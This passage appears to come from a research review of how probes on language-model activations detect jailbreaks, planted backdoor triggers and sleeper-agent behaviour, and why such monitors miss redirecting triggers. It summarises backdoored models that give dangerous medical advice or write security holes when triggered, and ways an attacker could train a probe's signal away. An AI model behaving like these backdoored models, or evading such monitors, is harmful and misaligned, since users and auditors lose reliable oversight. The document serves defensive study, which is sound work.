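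On Qwen2.5-7B, SafeProbing raised the average defense rate across seven jailbreaks from 31.0% without a defense to 95.1%. These figures don't transfer to a linear probe, because SafeProbing uses output probabilities rather than activations and runs its checks on a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model. The finding about timing might transfer, since running a linear probe only at the end would also give the user time to read the answer.

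A monitor also needs a rule for combining its readings. *TRACE* (2026) gives each token a risk $q_i$ between 0 and 1 and computes the total risk up to token $t$ as

$$R_t = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1 - q_i)$$

The total can only rise, so one harmless sentence can't cancel an earlier warning, but small errors also add up. If every token in a harmless answer has a risk of 0.1%, the total reaches 63% after 1,000 tokens. *TRACE* learns only from labels for whole answers, so the point where the total crosses the threshold doesn't show where the harm begins.

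Training on labels for individual tokens could help with this, but those labels have to be produced first. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built a set of 29,000 prompts and answers with such labels. Their monitor reached an F1 score above 0.95 after reading 18% of an answer on average. That is sooner than waiting for the whole answer, but it still means reading 90 tokens of a 500-token answer.

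### From jailbreaks to planted triggers

Chua and colleagues studied clever prompts given to unmodified models. They explicitly excluded attackers who change a model's weights, which planting a backdoor requires. They did fine-tune a HARC-trained Llama on harmful examples, and about 160 were enough to undo its protection. But they measured only how often the model complied afterwards, so the test doesn't show whether its harmful answers still had high harmfulness scores.

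The model's response to harmful text is the part most likely to carry over to backdoored models. Every token a model writes becomes input for the next step, whatever caused the model to write it. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested their probe on harmful openings written by a different model, up to 2,500 tokens long, and it flagged nearly all of them. The signal therefore doesn't depend on the monitored model having written the text. If a backdoor leaves the processing of harmful text intact, a triggered answer should produce a similar signal.

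In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of a model's weights, choosing those that supported harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks. The models then produced far fewer harmful answers under jailbreaks, yet could still recognize harmful requests and explain the risks. Producing harm and recognizing it therefore depend on partly different weights, so an attacker could change how a model produces harm without affecting how it recognizes harm. An attacker might also be able to use a backdoor to damage recognition while keeping the model's ability to produce harmful answers.

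The positions on the plane probably don't apply to triggers. A trigger such as the word "pls" is neither a persona nor a rewritten request, and its effect depends on how the attacker trained the model to respond to it. An auditor therefore can't tell from a trigger's appearance which of the two scores it will suppress.

A trigger at the end of a request leaves activations at earlier tokens unaffected, but every token of the answer comes after the trigger, so the trigger can influence every activation that a response-side probe reads. Backdoor training also directly makes the model more likely to write the answer when the trigger is present. Ordinary backdoor training doesn't specifically reward hiding the harmfulness signal, but an attacker who expects a probe could add a training term that does.

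The closest evidence for models with changed weights comes from *Any-Depth Alignment*, which reports that its defenses still worked after both harmless and adversarial fine-tuning. But that fine-tuning was not designed to make the model switch behavior only when a trigger appears. The probe also reads the kind of template token where refusal normally forms, so a trigger that suppresses refusal there before the answer might do so again when the monitor inserts the tokens partway through the answer. However, in a DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse after the tokens were inserted, the probe still flagged nearly every harmful answer, so its signal in that model reflected more than whether the model would refuse.

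A researcher who knows the trigger could test the main question with fairly little effort by placing the same harmful answer after a request with the trigger and after the same request without it, then comparing the response-side harmfulness scores at each token. The answer is identical in both cases, so its wording can't explain a difference in the scores. Running the same comparison on a clean copy of the model would show how much of the difference comes from the ordinary meaning of the trigger words.

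An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could try a rougher version by running a suspicious answer through the model again without the original prompt. Removing a harmful request should, if anything, make the context look less harmful, so if the answer's harmfulness score rises, something in the prompt was probably lowering it.

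## When a trigger produces harmful output from a harmless request

A harmful request contains harm that a probe could detect, even if the trigger hides part of it. A redirecting trigger instead works on a harmless request, such as the question about a child who has swallowed a cleaning product. The model answers that question with dangerous advice when the parent gives Singapore as the country.

Little in the parent's request should raise its score on the harmfulness direction. Words like "swallowed" and "cleaning product" may raise it somewhat, but they do so whichever country the parent names. The refusal score should also stay low, because the model would answer with or without the trigger. The same applies to Anthropic's sleeper agent, which answers harmless coding questions whichever year the prompt gives. If a trigger suppresses refusal, an auditor who has the prompt with and without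 the trigger can look for a drop in the refusal score, but a trigger that redirects the answer may not change either score.

This prediction follows from what the two directions measure, but no published study seems to have tested it on a redirecting backdoor. It could fail at the last template token, where the activation also carries information about the coming answer. If the model represents dangerous advice it is about to give somewhat like a dangerous request, a harmfulness probe at that token might detect that advice.

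A redirecting trigger may also weaken refusal as a side effect. Mahmoud and colleagues never trained their country-conditioned model to answer harmful requests, but it often answered them anyway. Attaching each incoming prompt to a fixed harmful request and checking whether refusal weakens might therefore expose this kind of trigger too.

Otherwise, the harm first appears in the answer. The response-side harmfulness direction might detect advice to give a child vinegar, but a small security hole in ordinary code is probably too subtle for it.

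### Triggers that cause refusal

When a trigger makes the model refuse to translate a sentence about the weather, the refusal score should be high and the harmfulness score low. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern when ordinary models wrongly refused harmless requests. Kim and colleagues' refusal-forcing backdoor produced answers with high refusal scores, which fits the prediction for the refusal score.

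The second half depends on how the backdoor works. The attacker's training data specifies only that the model should refuse, so the model could learn to do this by treating the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues showed that this is possible by adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request, which made the model refuse it. The harmfulness and refusal scores would then both rise, and the triggered prompt would look like an ordinary harmful request. A refusal probe should register the trigger either way.

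Mahmoud and colleagues offer some indirect support. They tested a training method meant to prevent backdoors, and it worked less well on backdoors that cause refusal. They suspect that these backdoors reuse the model's normal refusal mechanism. If so, a refusal probe is well suited to detecting them, but they did not measure the refusal direction.

Users can see these refusals anyway. They can also see the refusals from another of Mahmoud and colleagues' backdoors, a password lock that makes the model refuse every request until the user supplies the password. An auditor would notice the problem on the first prompt.

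### A trigger for French that French probes missed

A harmless backdoor that switches output from English to French is a useful test case because researchers have traced its trigger layer by layer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* studies this backdoor in Gaperon-8B, an open English-French model. The developers planted the trigger, a three-word Latin phrase of nine tokens, in the pretraining data.

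The researchers measured how strongly the model leans toward French by taking the average score of a set of French next tokens and subtracting the average for English ones. Call this difference $D$. They ran the model on a triggered prompt and saved its activations, then ran it again with random noise in place of the trigger. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one saved component, such as the output of a single layer's MLP step. The share of the trigger's effect that the component restores is

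$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{restored}} - D_{\text{noise}}}{D_{\text{triggered}} - D_{\text{noise}}}$$

Typical values of $D$ were about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise, so a component with 63% recovery would raise $D$ from −0.9 to about 3.1.

The trigger's effect develops in three phases. In layers 3 to 7 of 32, attention heads (the units within an attention step) gather information from the trigger tokens into the last position of the prompt. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then stays at that position through the middle layers, where almost nothing adds to it. The attention step at layer 17 may be an exception, with an average recovery of 22%, but its contribution varied a lot between prompts. Finally, the MLP step in the last layer turns the signal into French output and accounts for about 63% of the effect.

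The researchers trained a probe at each layer on 30 pairs of English and French sentences to test whether the signal was detectable in the intermediate layers. The probes detected natural French at every layer. On triggered prompts, they assigned French a probability near zero through most of the middle and late layers, and it returned to about 1 only at the last layer. But replacing the activation at the last position in any single layer stopped the switch to French, so the signal was present throughout, even where the probes missed it.

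They describe the hidden signal as orthogonal to the natural French direction, which they computed by averaging the differences between French sentences and their English translations. They caution that these differences agree well with each other only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the trigger is hardest to see, they report "no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to", so "orthogonal" is too strong a word for those layers. The failure of the probes doesn't depend on orthogonality, though, and shallow nonlinear probes failed too.

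A simpler explanation for that failure is that the probe may have learned to recognize the language of the input. In the training sentences, the model had read only French. A triggered prompt is English followed by Latin, and only the next word will be French, so such a probe would correctly classify the prompt as English. The study doesn't test an English prompt that asks for a French translation, which would have been a useful control because the model would read English and prepare to write French without any trigger.

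Under either explanation, a harmfulness probe trained on natural requests would miss a redirecting trigger. The trigger's signal may lie outside the directions that natural examples reveal. Or the probe may mainly reflect the content of the input, in which case it would miss the trigger even if the signal weren't hidden, because the input is a harmless question.

The last layer, where the French probes recovered, would probably be a less useful place to detect a trigger for harmful output. At the end of the prompt, this layer mostly encodes the first word of the answer. A French answer's first word is already French, but the harmful answer about the cleaning product begins "Stay calm", as good advice might.

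The model processes the Gaperon trigger more like natural French or German text than the probe results suggest. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied the same model family and listed the ten attention heads that matter most for the trigger and the ten that matter most when the context is naturally in French or German. In the 8B model, the lists share five heads for French and six for German, while chance would give less than one. Across three model sizes, the overlap ranges from three heads to six. Removing the shared heads clearly damaged German output but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, so the evidence for the French trigger is weaker.

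Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring the components that normally produce a behavior, since a trigger may have to act through them. They leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing components. The Gaperon results come from one harmless backdoor planted during pretraining, and a backdoor that an attacker adds later by fine-tuning could work differently.

### Defection probes

If the request is harmless and the model won't refuse it, an auditor could instead probe for signs that the model is about to misbehave. Anthropic's defection probes from 2024 are an early attempt at this. Each probe is the difference between the model's mean activations on incriminating and innocent answers to yes-or-no questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" Anthropic applied the probes to the final token of each test prompt.

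The probe built from the single question about being a helpful AI reached an AUROC of 0.993 on the sleeper agent. It ran before the model had written any code, so it must have detected a sign that the model would write a security hole, rather than the hole itself.

However, the wording of the questions mattered less than one might expect. Questions with plain factual answers unrelated to danger gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Anthropic found that this was because the largest source of variation in the activations for coding questions, a little before the middle of the network, was whether the prompt would set off the backdoor. Many directions will pick up part of such a large difference.

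The contrast questions were still useful because they gave a good direction without any triggered prompts. Most random directions performed poorly, and an auditor could only have identified the best one by testing it on triggered prompts. But we can't tell from this experiment how well the questions would work on a backdoor that produces a weaker internal signal.

In a harder test, Mahmoud and colleagues built a defection probe from 50 similar questions, such as "Are you waiting for a trigger?", and tried it on six models with several backdoors each. The average AUROC ranged from 0.396 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.672 in Qwen3-32B. An average below 0.5 means that triggered prompts tended to score lower than clean ones. Flipping the sign of the probe would fix this, but an auditor without triggered examples wouldn't know to do it.

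These backdoors differ from Anthropic's in behavior as well as strength. One trigger, for example, makes the model mislabel the sentiment of a sentence, which has little to do with being dangerous or dishonest. Some of the decline is therefore to be expected from a probe for bad conduct. But the averages also include jailbreaks and dangerous advice, where the probe should have had an advantage.

### Features that different backdoors share

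Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a target that doesn't depend on any human description of bad behavior. They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, where each feature has its own direction. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored one, and calculated how much each feature changed:

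$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{backdoored}} - z_i^{\text{clean}}\big]$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and the average is over the prompts. Both models receive the same prompts, so the difference comes from the changed weights.

They did this in Qwen3-8B for three backdoors: a jailbreak, the password lock, and a trigger that makes the model write a threatening sentence. For each backdoor, they kept the ten features that changed most. Of the roughly 65,000 features in the dictionary, five appeared in at least two of the three lists. They interpret these five as a switch between modes of behavior, because the same features affect backdoors with very different outputs.

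The overlap is far too large to be random, but it could come from fine-tuning itself rather than a shared backdoor mechanism. All three backdoors came from similar fine-tuning runs, which may change the same features whatever the training data contains. Applying the procedure to a model fine-tuned on harmless data would test this, but Mahmoud and colleagues don't report such a control.

For detection, the researchers trained a small classifier on the ten features that changed most in the jailbreak backdoor, then used it unchanged on the other backdoors. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the six models. The best single feature did better, at 0.70 to 0.87, but an auditor might not know in advance which feature that is. The averages slightly overstate how well the classifier transfers, because they include the jailbreak backdoor on which it was trained. The Qwen3-8B average also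 excludes a backdoor that the researchers planted by editing the weights directly, on which the classifier's AUROC was only 0.52.

The results for individual backdoors are more useful here than the averages. The table gives AUROCs for the country trigger, which redirects harmless requests, and for the trigger that causes refusal.

| Model | Country trigger, defection probe | Country trigger, feature classifier | Refusal trigger, defection probe | Refusal trigger, feature classifier |
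|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.823 | 0.596 | 0.698 | 0.895 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.812 | 0.609 | 0.708 | 0.753 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.752 | 0.533 | 0.819 | 0.767 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.712 | 0.636 | 0.365 | 0.823 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.160 | 0.867 | 0.849 | 0.801 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.611 | 0.730 | 0.309 | 0.288 |

On the country trigger, the defection probe beats the feature classifier in four of the six models, even though its overall average is lower in five. This makes some sense, because giving dangerous medical advice is closer to what the probe's questions describe than mislabeling a sentence is. But in Gemma-3-12B the probe ranks nearly every pair in the wrong order, so relying on it would be worse than guessing.

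Even the signals with good AUROCs would be weak detectors. If their scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.823 corresponds to catching about 16% of triggered prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

It's also unclear whether the country results apply to harmless requests. Mahmoud and colleagues list the test prompts for the other backdoors but not for the country backdoor. They used openly harmful requests to find the features that changed most in the country model. If the detection test also used openly harmful requests, its scores are weak evidence about harmless ones like a parent's question.

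One kind of backdoor barely activated the shared features. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on examples that paired the year 2027 with content about Israel and other years with dishes from various other countries. When a prompt dated 2027 asks for the world's best intelligence agency, a model trained this way names Israel's. The two features that controlled the behavior were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. A trigger that shifts the model's opinions on one subject may therefore leave no general sign of misbehavior.

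Another attempt with sparse autoencoders found nothing clear. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research program on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) compared the features active in a small poisoned question-answering model when the input contained the trigger word "playfully", the decoy word "talkative" or neither. At several layers, the sets of active features differed more in the poisoned model than in a clean one, but this was also true when neither of the inputs being compared contained the trigger. Without the decoy, the difference could have been mistaken for an effect of the trigger. The test covered only one poisoned model and one clean one, of a much older type, so it doesn't contradict Mahmoud and colleagues.

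An auditor can also compare individual neurons instead of learned features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version, and reports that this helps auditors find hidden behaviors, including backdoors. The approach requires the base model but no definition of harm or refusal.

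### Why detecting a behavior doesn't mean controlling it

A direction that detects a backdoor may not switch it off. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. Pushing the models' activations along a defection direction built from six of Anthropic's questions worked no better than pushing along random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger itself did better, but an auditor would first have to find the trigger, which is the harder problem.

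The reason is that detection and control depend on different things. Let $\delta$ be the change that a trigger makes to an activation, and let $d$ be the probe's direction. The probe's score changes by $d \cdot \delta$. Suppose that the later layers produce the bad behavior in proportion to the activation's component along another direction, $w$. If an auditor removes the component along $d$, the trigger's remaining effect on behavior is

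$$w \cdot \delta - (d \cdot \delta)(d \cdot w)$$

For example, take $\delta$ = (3, 4), $d$ = (1, 0) and $w$ = (0, 1). The probe's score rises by 3, so it could be an excellent detector. But $d \cdot w$ is zero, so removing the component along $d$ leaves the trigger's effect on behavior at 4. Pushing harder along $d$ doesn't help either. In a real model, it moves the activations far outside the range that later layers normally receive, which can ruin the output. Harabor and colleagues note that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss this damage because it appears in the model's written answers.

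Mahmoud and colleagues found that a defection direction can start a behavior more easily than it can stop one. Adding the direction to clean prompts made the model give country-style dangerous advice 99% of the time. Subtracting it from triggered prompts reduced the attack's success rate by only 38%, and by 4% for the backdoor that causes refusal.

The 99% is limited evidence about how the trigger works, because a strong push along the defection direction might cause bad advice by a different route. Mahmoud and colleagues don't report the effect of random directions of the same strength. The defection direction also made the model mislabel sentiment on every clean prompt, possibly just because the push disrupted its ability to do the task. *Ghost Hunt* usefully includes random directions for comparison, although it tested stopping the backdoor rather than starting it.

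Single features gave better control. Suppressing one of the five shared features reduced the country trigger's success by 81%, and suppressing another reduced it by 79%. Amplifying a third feature caused the dangerous advice on 78% of clean prompts, but suppressing it reduced the trigger's success by only 14%. So a feature can produce the behavior without being necessary for the trigger to work.

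A probe can detect triggered behavior through a signal that doesn't cause that behavior, but such a probe may not keep working for long. If the backdoor works equally well without the signal, an attacker can train the signal away with little effort. A signal that the backdoor depends on would be harder to remove.

### What probes achieve when the trigger is known

The TrojAI program, which produced the report by Reese and colleagues, tested linear probes under much easier conditions. Its researchers knew every trigger and used triggered prompts to compute a difference-of-means direction at each layer. The first 40 models in the collection contained backdoors with a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response. At the best layer for each backdoor, the probes had a mean AUROC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993.

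The gap between the mean and the median comes from where the response appears. The mean AUROC was 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to give the response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. The other training details examined, including the share of poisoned data and the length of the trigger, mattered far less.

Redirected answers are probably more like the second group, since the dangerous part of a medical answer or a program often comes well after the start. But a delay doesn't rule out a strong signal. A probe built without the trigger reached 0.993 on Anthropic's sleeper agent, which also wrote its security hole partway through the code.

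Part of the drop to 0.865 could come from the way the researchers labeled the data. They counted a prompt as positive only if it contained the trigger and the response appeared within the next 50 tokens. If the response came later or not at all, they counted the prompt as negative, even though the trigger was present. Suppose a share $f$ of triggered prompts falls into this group, and a probe detects the trigger perfectly but can't predict the timing of the response. With equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, its AUROC would be

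$$\frac{1 + f/2}{1 + f}$$

which is 0.865 when $f$ is 0.37. So a perfect trigger detector could get the lower score if 37% of triggered prompts didn't produce the response in time. One result counts against this explanation. Among backdoors with delayed responses, those that succeeded more often did not have higher AUROCs. However, the program may have measured success over a different length of text.

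The researchers also cut each triggered prompt off right after the trigger, so the probes read the trigger's last token. In deployment, a user may write several more sentences after the trigger, which could weaken the signal at the end of the prompt. To check that the probes weren't just recognizing one word, the researchers repeated the test with the trigger's last word added to the clean prompts. The probes then did no better than guessing on the raw input, but they improved within the first few layers and leveled off after about the fourth. This rules out recognition of the last word alone, but a probe could still succeed by recognizing the complete phrase, whether or not the model was about to produce harmful output.

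These scores are best treated as a rough upper limit on how well an auditor could do without the trigger. Finding the trigger first would remove much of that disadvantage. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that makes a suspect model reproduce some of the poisoned examples it memorized in training, then uses unusual patterns in attention and output to reconstruct the trigger. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* instead compares the suspect with a clean public model, and reports a signal even on inputs that don't quite set off the backdoor, which can help guide a search for the trigger.

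Neither approach generally makes the trigger easy to find. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of methods and found that some could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. The scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues depends on memorized training examples, and there may be fewer of these when an attacker edits the weights directly.

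## False alarms and surface cues in harmfulness probes

Most tests of harmfulness probes take harmful prompts from one collection and harmless prompts from another. The collections differ in harm and usually also in vocabulary, length and phrasing, and a linear probe will use whatever separates them. The final punctuation that distinguished AdvBench prompts was easy to remove, but other cues are harder to find.

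If probes mostly respond to wording, some of the encouraging results are less impressive. For instance, a signal based on a prompt's words would survive abliteration too, because abliteration doesn't change those words. Such a probe might also miss a triggered request phrased in an unfamiliar way.

### Probes compared with word counts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using the last layer's activation at the last token of the prompt. The probes were more than 98% accurate when the training and test prompts came from the same collections.

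They then gave the same task to naive Bayes, a simple method with no access to a language model. It counts how often each word or short sequence of words occurs in each class and combines the counts into a probability. Its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. Since word counts are enough to do well on this task, the probes' success on it is no evidence that they detect anything more than words, though they may.

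The probes did much worse on unfamiliar prompt collections. The table shows results for two of the models. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions.

| Model | Harmful training prompts | Accuracy on familiar data | Harmless Dolly prompts passed | Harmful HarmBench prompts caught | Harmful AdvBench prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
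| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The probe in the last row is worse than no probe. It flags 5.4% of the harmless prompts from Dolly but only 0.5% of the harmful ones from HarmBench. This is likely because its harmful training prompts are mostly questions, while the harmless ones from Alpaca are mostly instructions. The probe may have learned to tell questions from instructions, which would make it miss the harmful prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, since those are instructions.

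To test the role of phrasing, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes classified most of them as harmless. For the AdvBench rewrites in Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 20.6% to 96.0%.

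Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learn phrasing and alarming words rather than harm. The evidence that phrasing matters is strong, but the test can't rule out that harm matters too. The probes never saw harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones during training, so training didn't force the threshold to fall between a question about a bomb and a similarly phrased question about bread. The bomb question might still score well above the bread question, with both above the threshold.

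When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of prompts from four collections, including HarmBench and AdvBench. Those collections also differ in wording, so this isn't a perfect control, but it suggests that the probes failed because of how they were trained, not because the models can't tell safe prompts from unsafe ones.

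### Separation in an untrained network

The post *harmfulness directions in olmo* follows the open model Olmo 3 7B through 39 checkpoints, from near its random starting weights to the finished chat model. At each checkpoint, the post computes difference-of-means directions for seven kinds of harm and tests them on new prompts from the same collections.

AUROC is already close to its ceiling near random initialization, before the model can have learned any concept of harm. This is possible because an untrained network still gives each token its own random vector. If harmful prompts use some words more often than harmless ones do, the average activations of the two classes differ, and the direction between them tracks how often those words appear.

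The post then has a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary without changing their meaning. For some kinds of harm, AUROC at the early checkpoints drops from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy violations, it stays near 1 even at initialization, so the rewriting must have left some other cue.

A more useful control compares the original harmful prompts with Wang and colleagues' cleaned versions of them. AUROC then starts near chance in the untrained network and rises fairly steadily during training. The two classes share their phrasing, so this rise suggests that the trained model's directions respond to content. It also supports the suspicion that Wang and colleagues' fixed threshold hid a real difference in scores. When the harmless prompts are the rephrased versions instead, AUROC is high again at the early checkpoints.

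### Evidence that probes read more than wording

Llorente-Saguer fitted directions on AdvBench and Alpaca and tested them on collections they had never seen. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench and JailbreakBench. One of the harmless collections was XSTest, whose safe prompts sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. These are average AUROCs over the 12 models:

| Harmful prompts | Compared with Alpaca | Compared with XSTest |
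|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (familiar) | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

The probe did slightly better on XSTest than on Alpaca, which is hard to explain if it reacted mainly to alarming words, because such a probe should do worse on XSTest. Something else about the XSTest prompts, such as their length, may have helped, since max-pooling over more tokens tends to give larger values.

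Wang and colleagues' probes, by contrast, flagged 40% to 80% of the safe XSTest prompts. Training data probably explains part of the difference, since AdvBench and Alpaca both consist of instructions and a probe can't separate them by telling questions from instructions. The metric explains another part, because a shift in all the scores changes which prompts cross a fixed threshold but doesn't change AUROC. Llorente-Saguer's result shows that a probe's ranking of prompts carries over to new data, but an alarm with a fixed threshold may still flag many safe prompts, as Wang and colleagues' probes did.

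*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites earlier work by Fomin in which AUROC for malicious prompts was 8 to 16 points lower (on a scale of 100) when the training data did not include the test collection. The paper's own experiments leave out one collection at a time from a set of 13, which includes jailbreaks, injected instructions and ordinary chat.

They recovered some of the loss with little extra computation. After the user's message, they added an instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign, read the activation at the end of it, and then removed the instruction so that the answer wouldn't change. This raised average AUROC by 3.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 points in Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.6 points in Qwen3.5-9B.

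Asking the models to choose between the meaningless classes "A" and "B" worked almost as well, with gains of 3.6 points for Llama and 2.7 for Gemma, while an unrelated fact about the ocean gave Llama no gain. The improvement in ranking therefore seems to come from asking the model to classify, not from naming harm, although naming the real classes did help at strict thresholds. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects true harmfulness.

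The most direct test of alarming words comes from *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*. It sorts prompts by whether they are harmful and whether they contain words from a list of alarming terms, with both the list and the labels fixed in advance. Each of the four groups has 120 prompts. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Prompts | Source | Refused | Average probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
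| Harmful, with alarming words | AdvBench | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, without alarming words | AdvBench | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless, with alarming words | XSTest | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless, without alarming words | Alpaca | 8% | 0.035 |

Refusal depends more on harm than on alarming words. In a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor raises the odds of refusal, harm had a coefficient of 5.12 and alarming words had 2.20. The coefficient for alarming words is probably too high, because the two harmless groups come from different collections and differ in more than vocabulary.

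The two harmful groups come from the same collection, which makes them easier to compare, but the model refused every prompt in both, so the comparison can't show whether alarming words make refusal more likely. In the same test on SmolLM2, a model that refuses less, the words had a small effect. SmolLM2 refused 66% of the harmful prompts with alarming words and 59% of those without, compared with 12% of the harmless prompts with alarming words.

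The evidence is a little weaker for the probe than for refusal. The probe's score barely changes when the alarming words are missing, so it does not depend on that particular list. But the prompts with and without those words share the style of AdvBench, and a probe that had learned this style would also score them equally. The low average for XSTest is more informative. On those prompts, the probe was a much better guide to harm than the model's refusals.

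These results suggest that a harmfulness probe responds to both the content and the wording of a prompt, and that the training prompts largely determine how much each affects it. Pairs of prompts that differ only in harm would be the obvious training data for an auditor, though producing them takes more work than downloading two collections.

### Different kinds of harm

Even a probe that detects harmfulness may detect only some kinds of it. *harmfulness directions in olmo* also finds the differences between risk categories that Zhao and colleagues reported. Its directions for violence, financial crime, non-violent crime and drugs stay fairly close together throughout training, but the direction for privacy violations remains apart. Some of this pattern is present in the untrained network, so differences in vocabulary probably contribute to it.

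Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They trained a probe for each of 55 kinds of harm in Llama-3.1-8B, from employment scams to racial hatred, and measured how many dimensions the probes' 55 directions span. At all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their total squared length. If the 55 directions all have the same length, they are within about 13 degrees of that common direction on average.

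However, every probe contrasted its kind of harm with ordinary Alpaca instructions, using only ten prompts on each side. Anything that distinguishes the harmful collection from Alpaca, including its style, would push all 55 directions the same way. The words that scored highest also suggest that the probes picked up such shared differences. Those for the weapons probe included "Talal", "the" and "Halifax", and the list for the data theft probe was nearly the same.

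The single direction also didn't hold all the information. After Shah and colleagues deleted each probe's direction from the activations, new probes still averaged about 87% accuracy, compared with 90% before. On unfamiliar data, the original probes averaged only 65% accuracy on the output of the attention step and 60% on the residual stream, even though the harmless prompts were school mathematics problems, which should be easy to tell apart from requests for help with a crime.

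Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, offer a way to reconcile the two views. They wrote pairs of prompts that match in topic and form, such as plans for a hidden indoor operation to grow cannabis or heirloom tomatoes. From these they computed a harmfulness direction for each of 11 categories and a general one from all categories together. If $v_c$ is the difference of means for category $c$ and $\hat{v}_g$ is the general direction with length one, the part specific to the category is

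$$\tilde{v}_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat{v}_g)\,\hat{v}_g$$

They added this remainder to the activations of harmless requests and asked the model whether the request could cause harm, as in Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion task. The remainders for hate and violence and for adult content had the largest effects in all three models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the remainder for hate and violence raised the share of "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points. Several other remainders had little or no effect, so they seem to represent the category's topic rather than its harmfulness.

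A probe along the general harmfulness direction can't detect these remainders at the same layer, because they are perpendicular to it. It may detect them at later layers, because adding a remainder usually moved the activations there toward the general direction, and by more than a random perpendicular change did. This is a reason to try a general probe at a layer somewhat past the one where a category's own direction works best.

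Some invented numbers show what a probe trained on one category could miss. Suppose fraud requests average (3, 3, 0) and weapons requests average (3, 0, 3), where the first coordinate is general harm and the other two are specific to each category. Harmless requests average zero, and scores have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The cosine between the two categories is then 0.5. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, probes built from different training data catch these shares:

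| Probe trained on | Fraud requests caught | Weapons requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud only | 97% | 42% |
| Both in equal parts | 91% | 91% |

The fraud probe still has an AUROC of 0.93 on weapons requests, so its failure on them might go unnoticed. Mixing the two categories in training makes the probe slightly worse on fraud but much better on weapons, so an auditor who doesn't know what a backdoor is for should train on as many kinds of harm as possible.

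Running a separate probe for each category and taking the highest score, as Shah and colleagues did for their test on unfamiliar data, can increase false alarms. If 55 independent probes each flagged 1% of harmless requests, 42% of harmless requests would be flagged by at least one probe. Probes with similar directions flag many of the same harmless requests, so the actual rate would be lower, but the auditor would still need to set the threshold for the combined score.

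Refusal is more uniform than harmfulness in its effects, but not in its geometry. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B and found typical cosine similarities between them of only 0.4 to 0.6. The safety-related directions were more alike, but some of the 11 kinds are unrelated to safety, such as declining a request because it is incomplete. Yet adding any of the 11 directions increased refusal in nearly the same way, and the choice of direction mostly affected the wording of the refusal.

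When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) similarly reports that, in the same model, removing features aligned with one category's refusal direction selectively reduced refusals in that category. A refusal probe trained on harmful requests should therefore cover most kinds of harm, but it may miss a trigger that makes the model refuse for an unusual reason.

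### What AUROC leaves out

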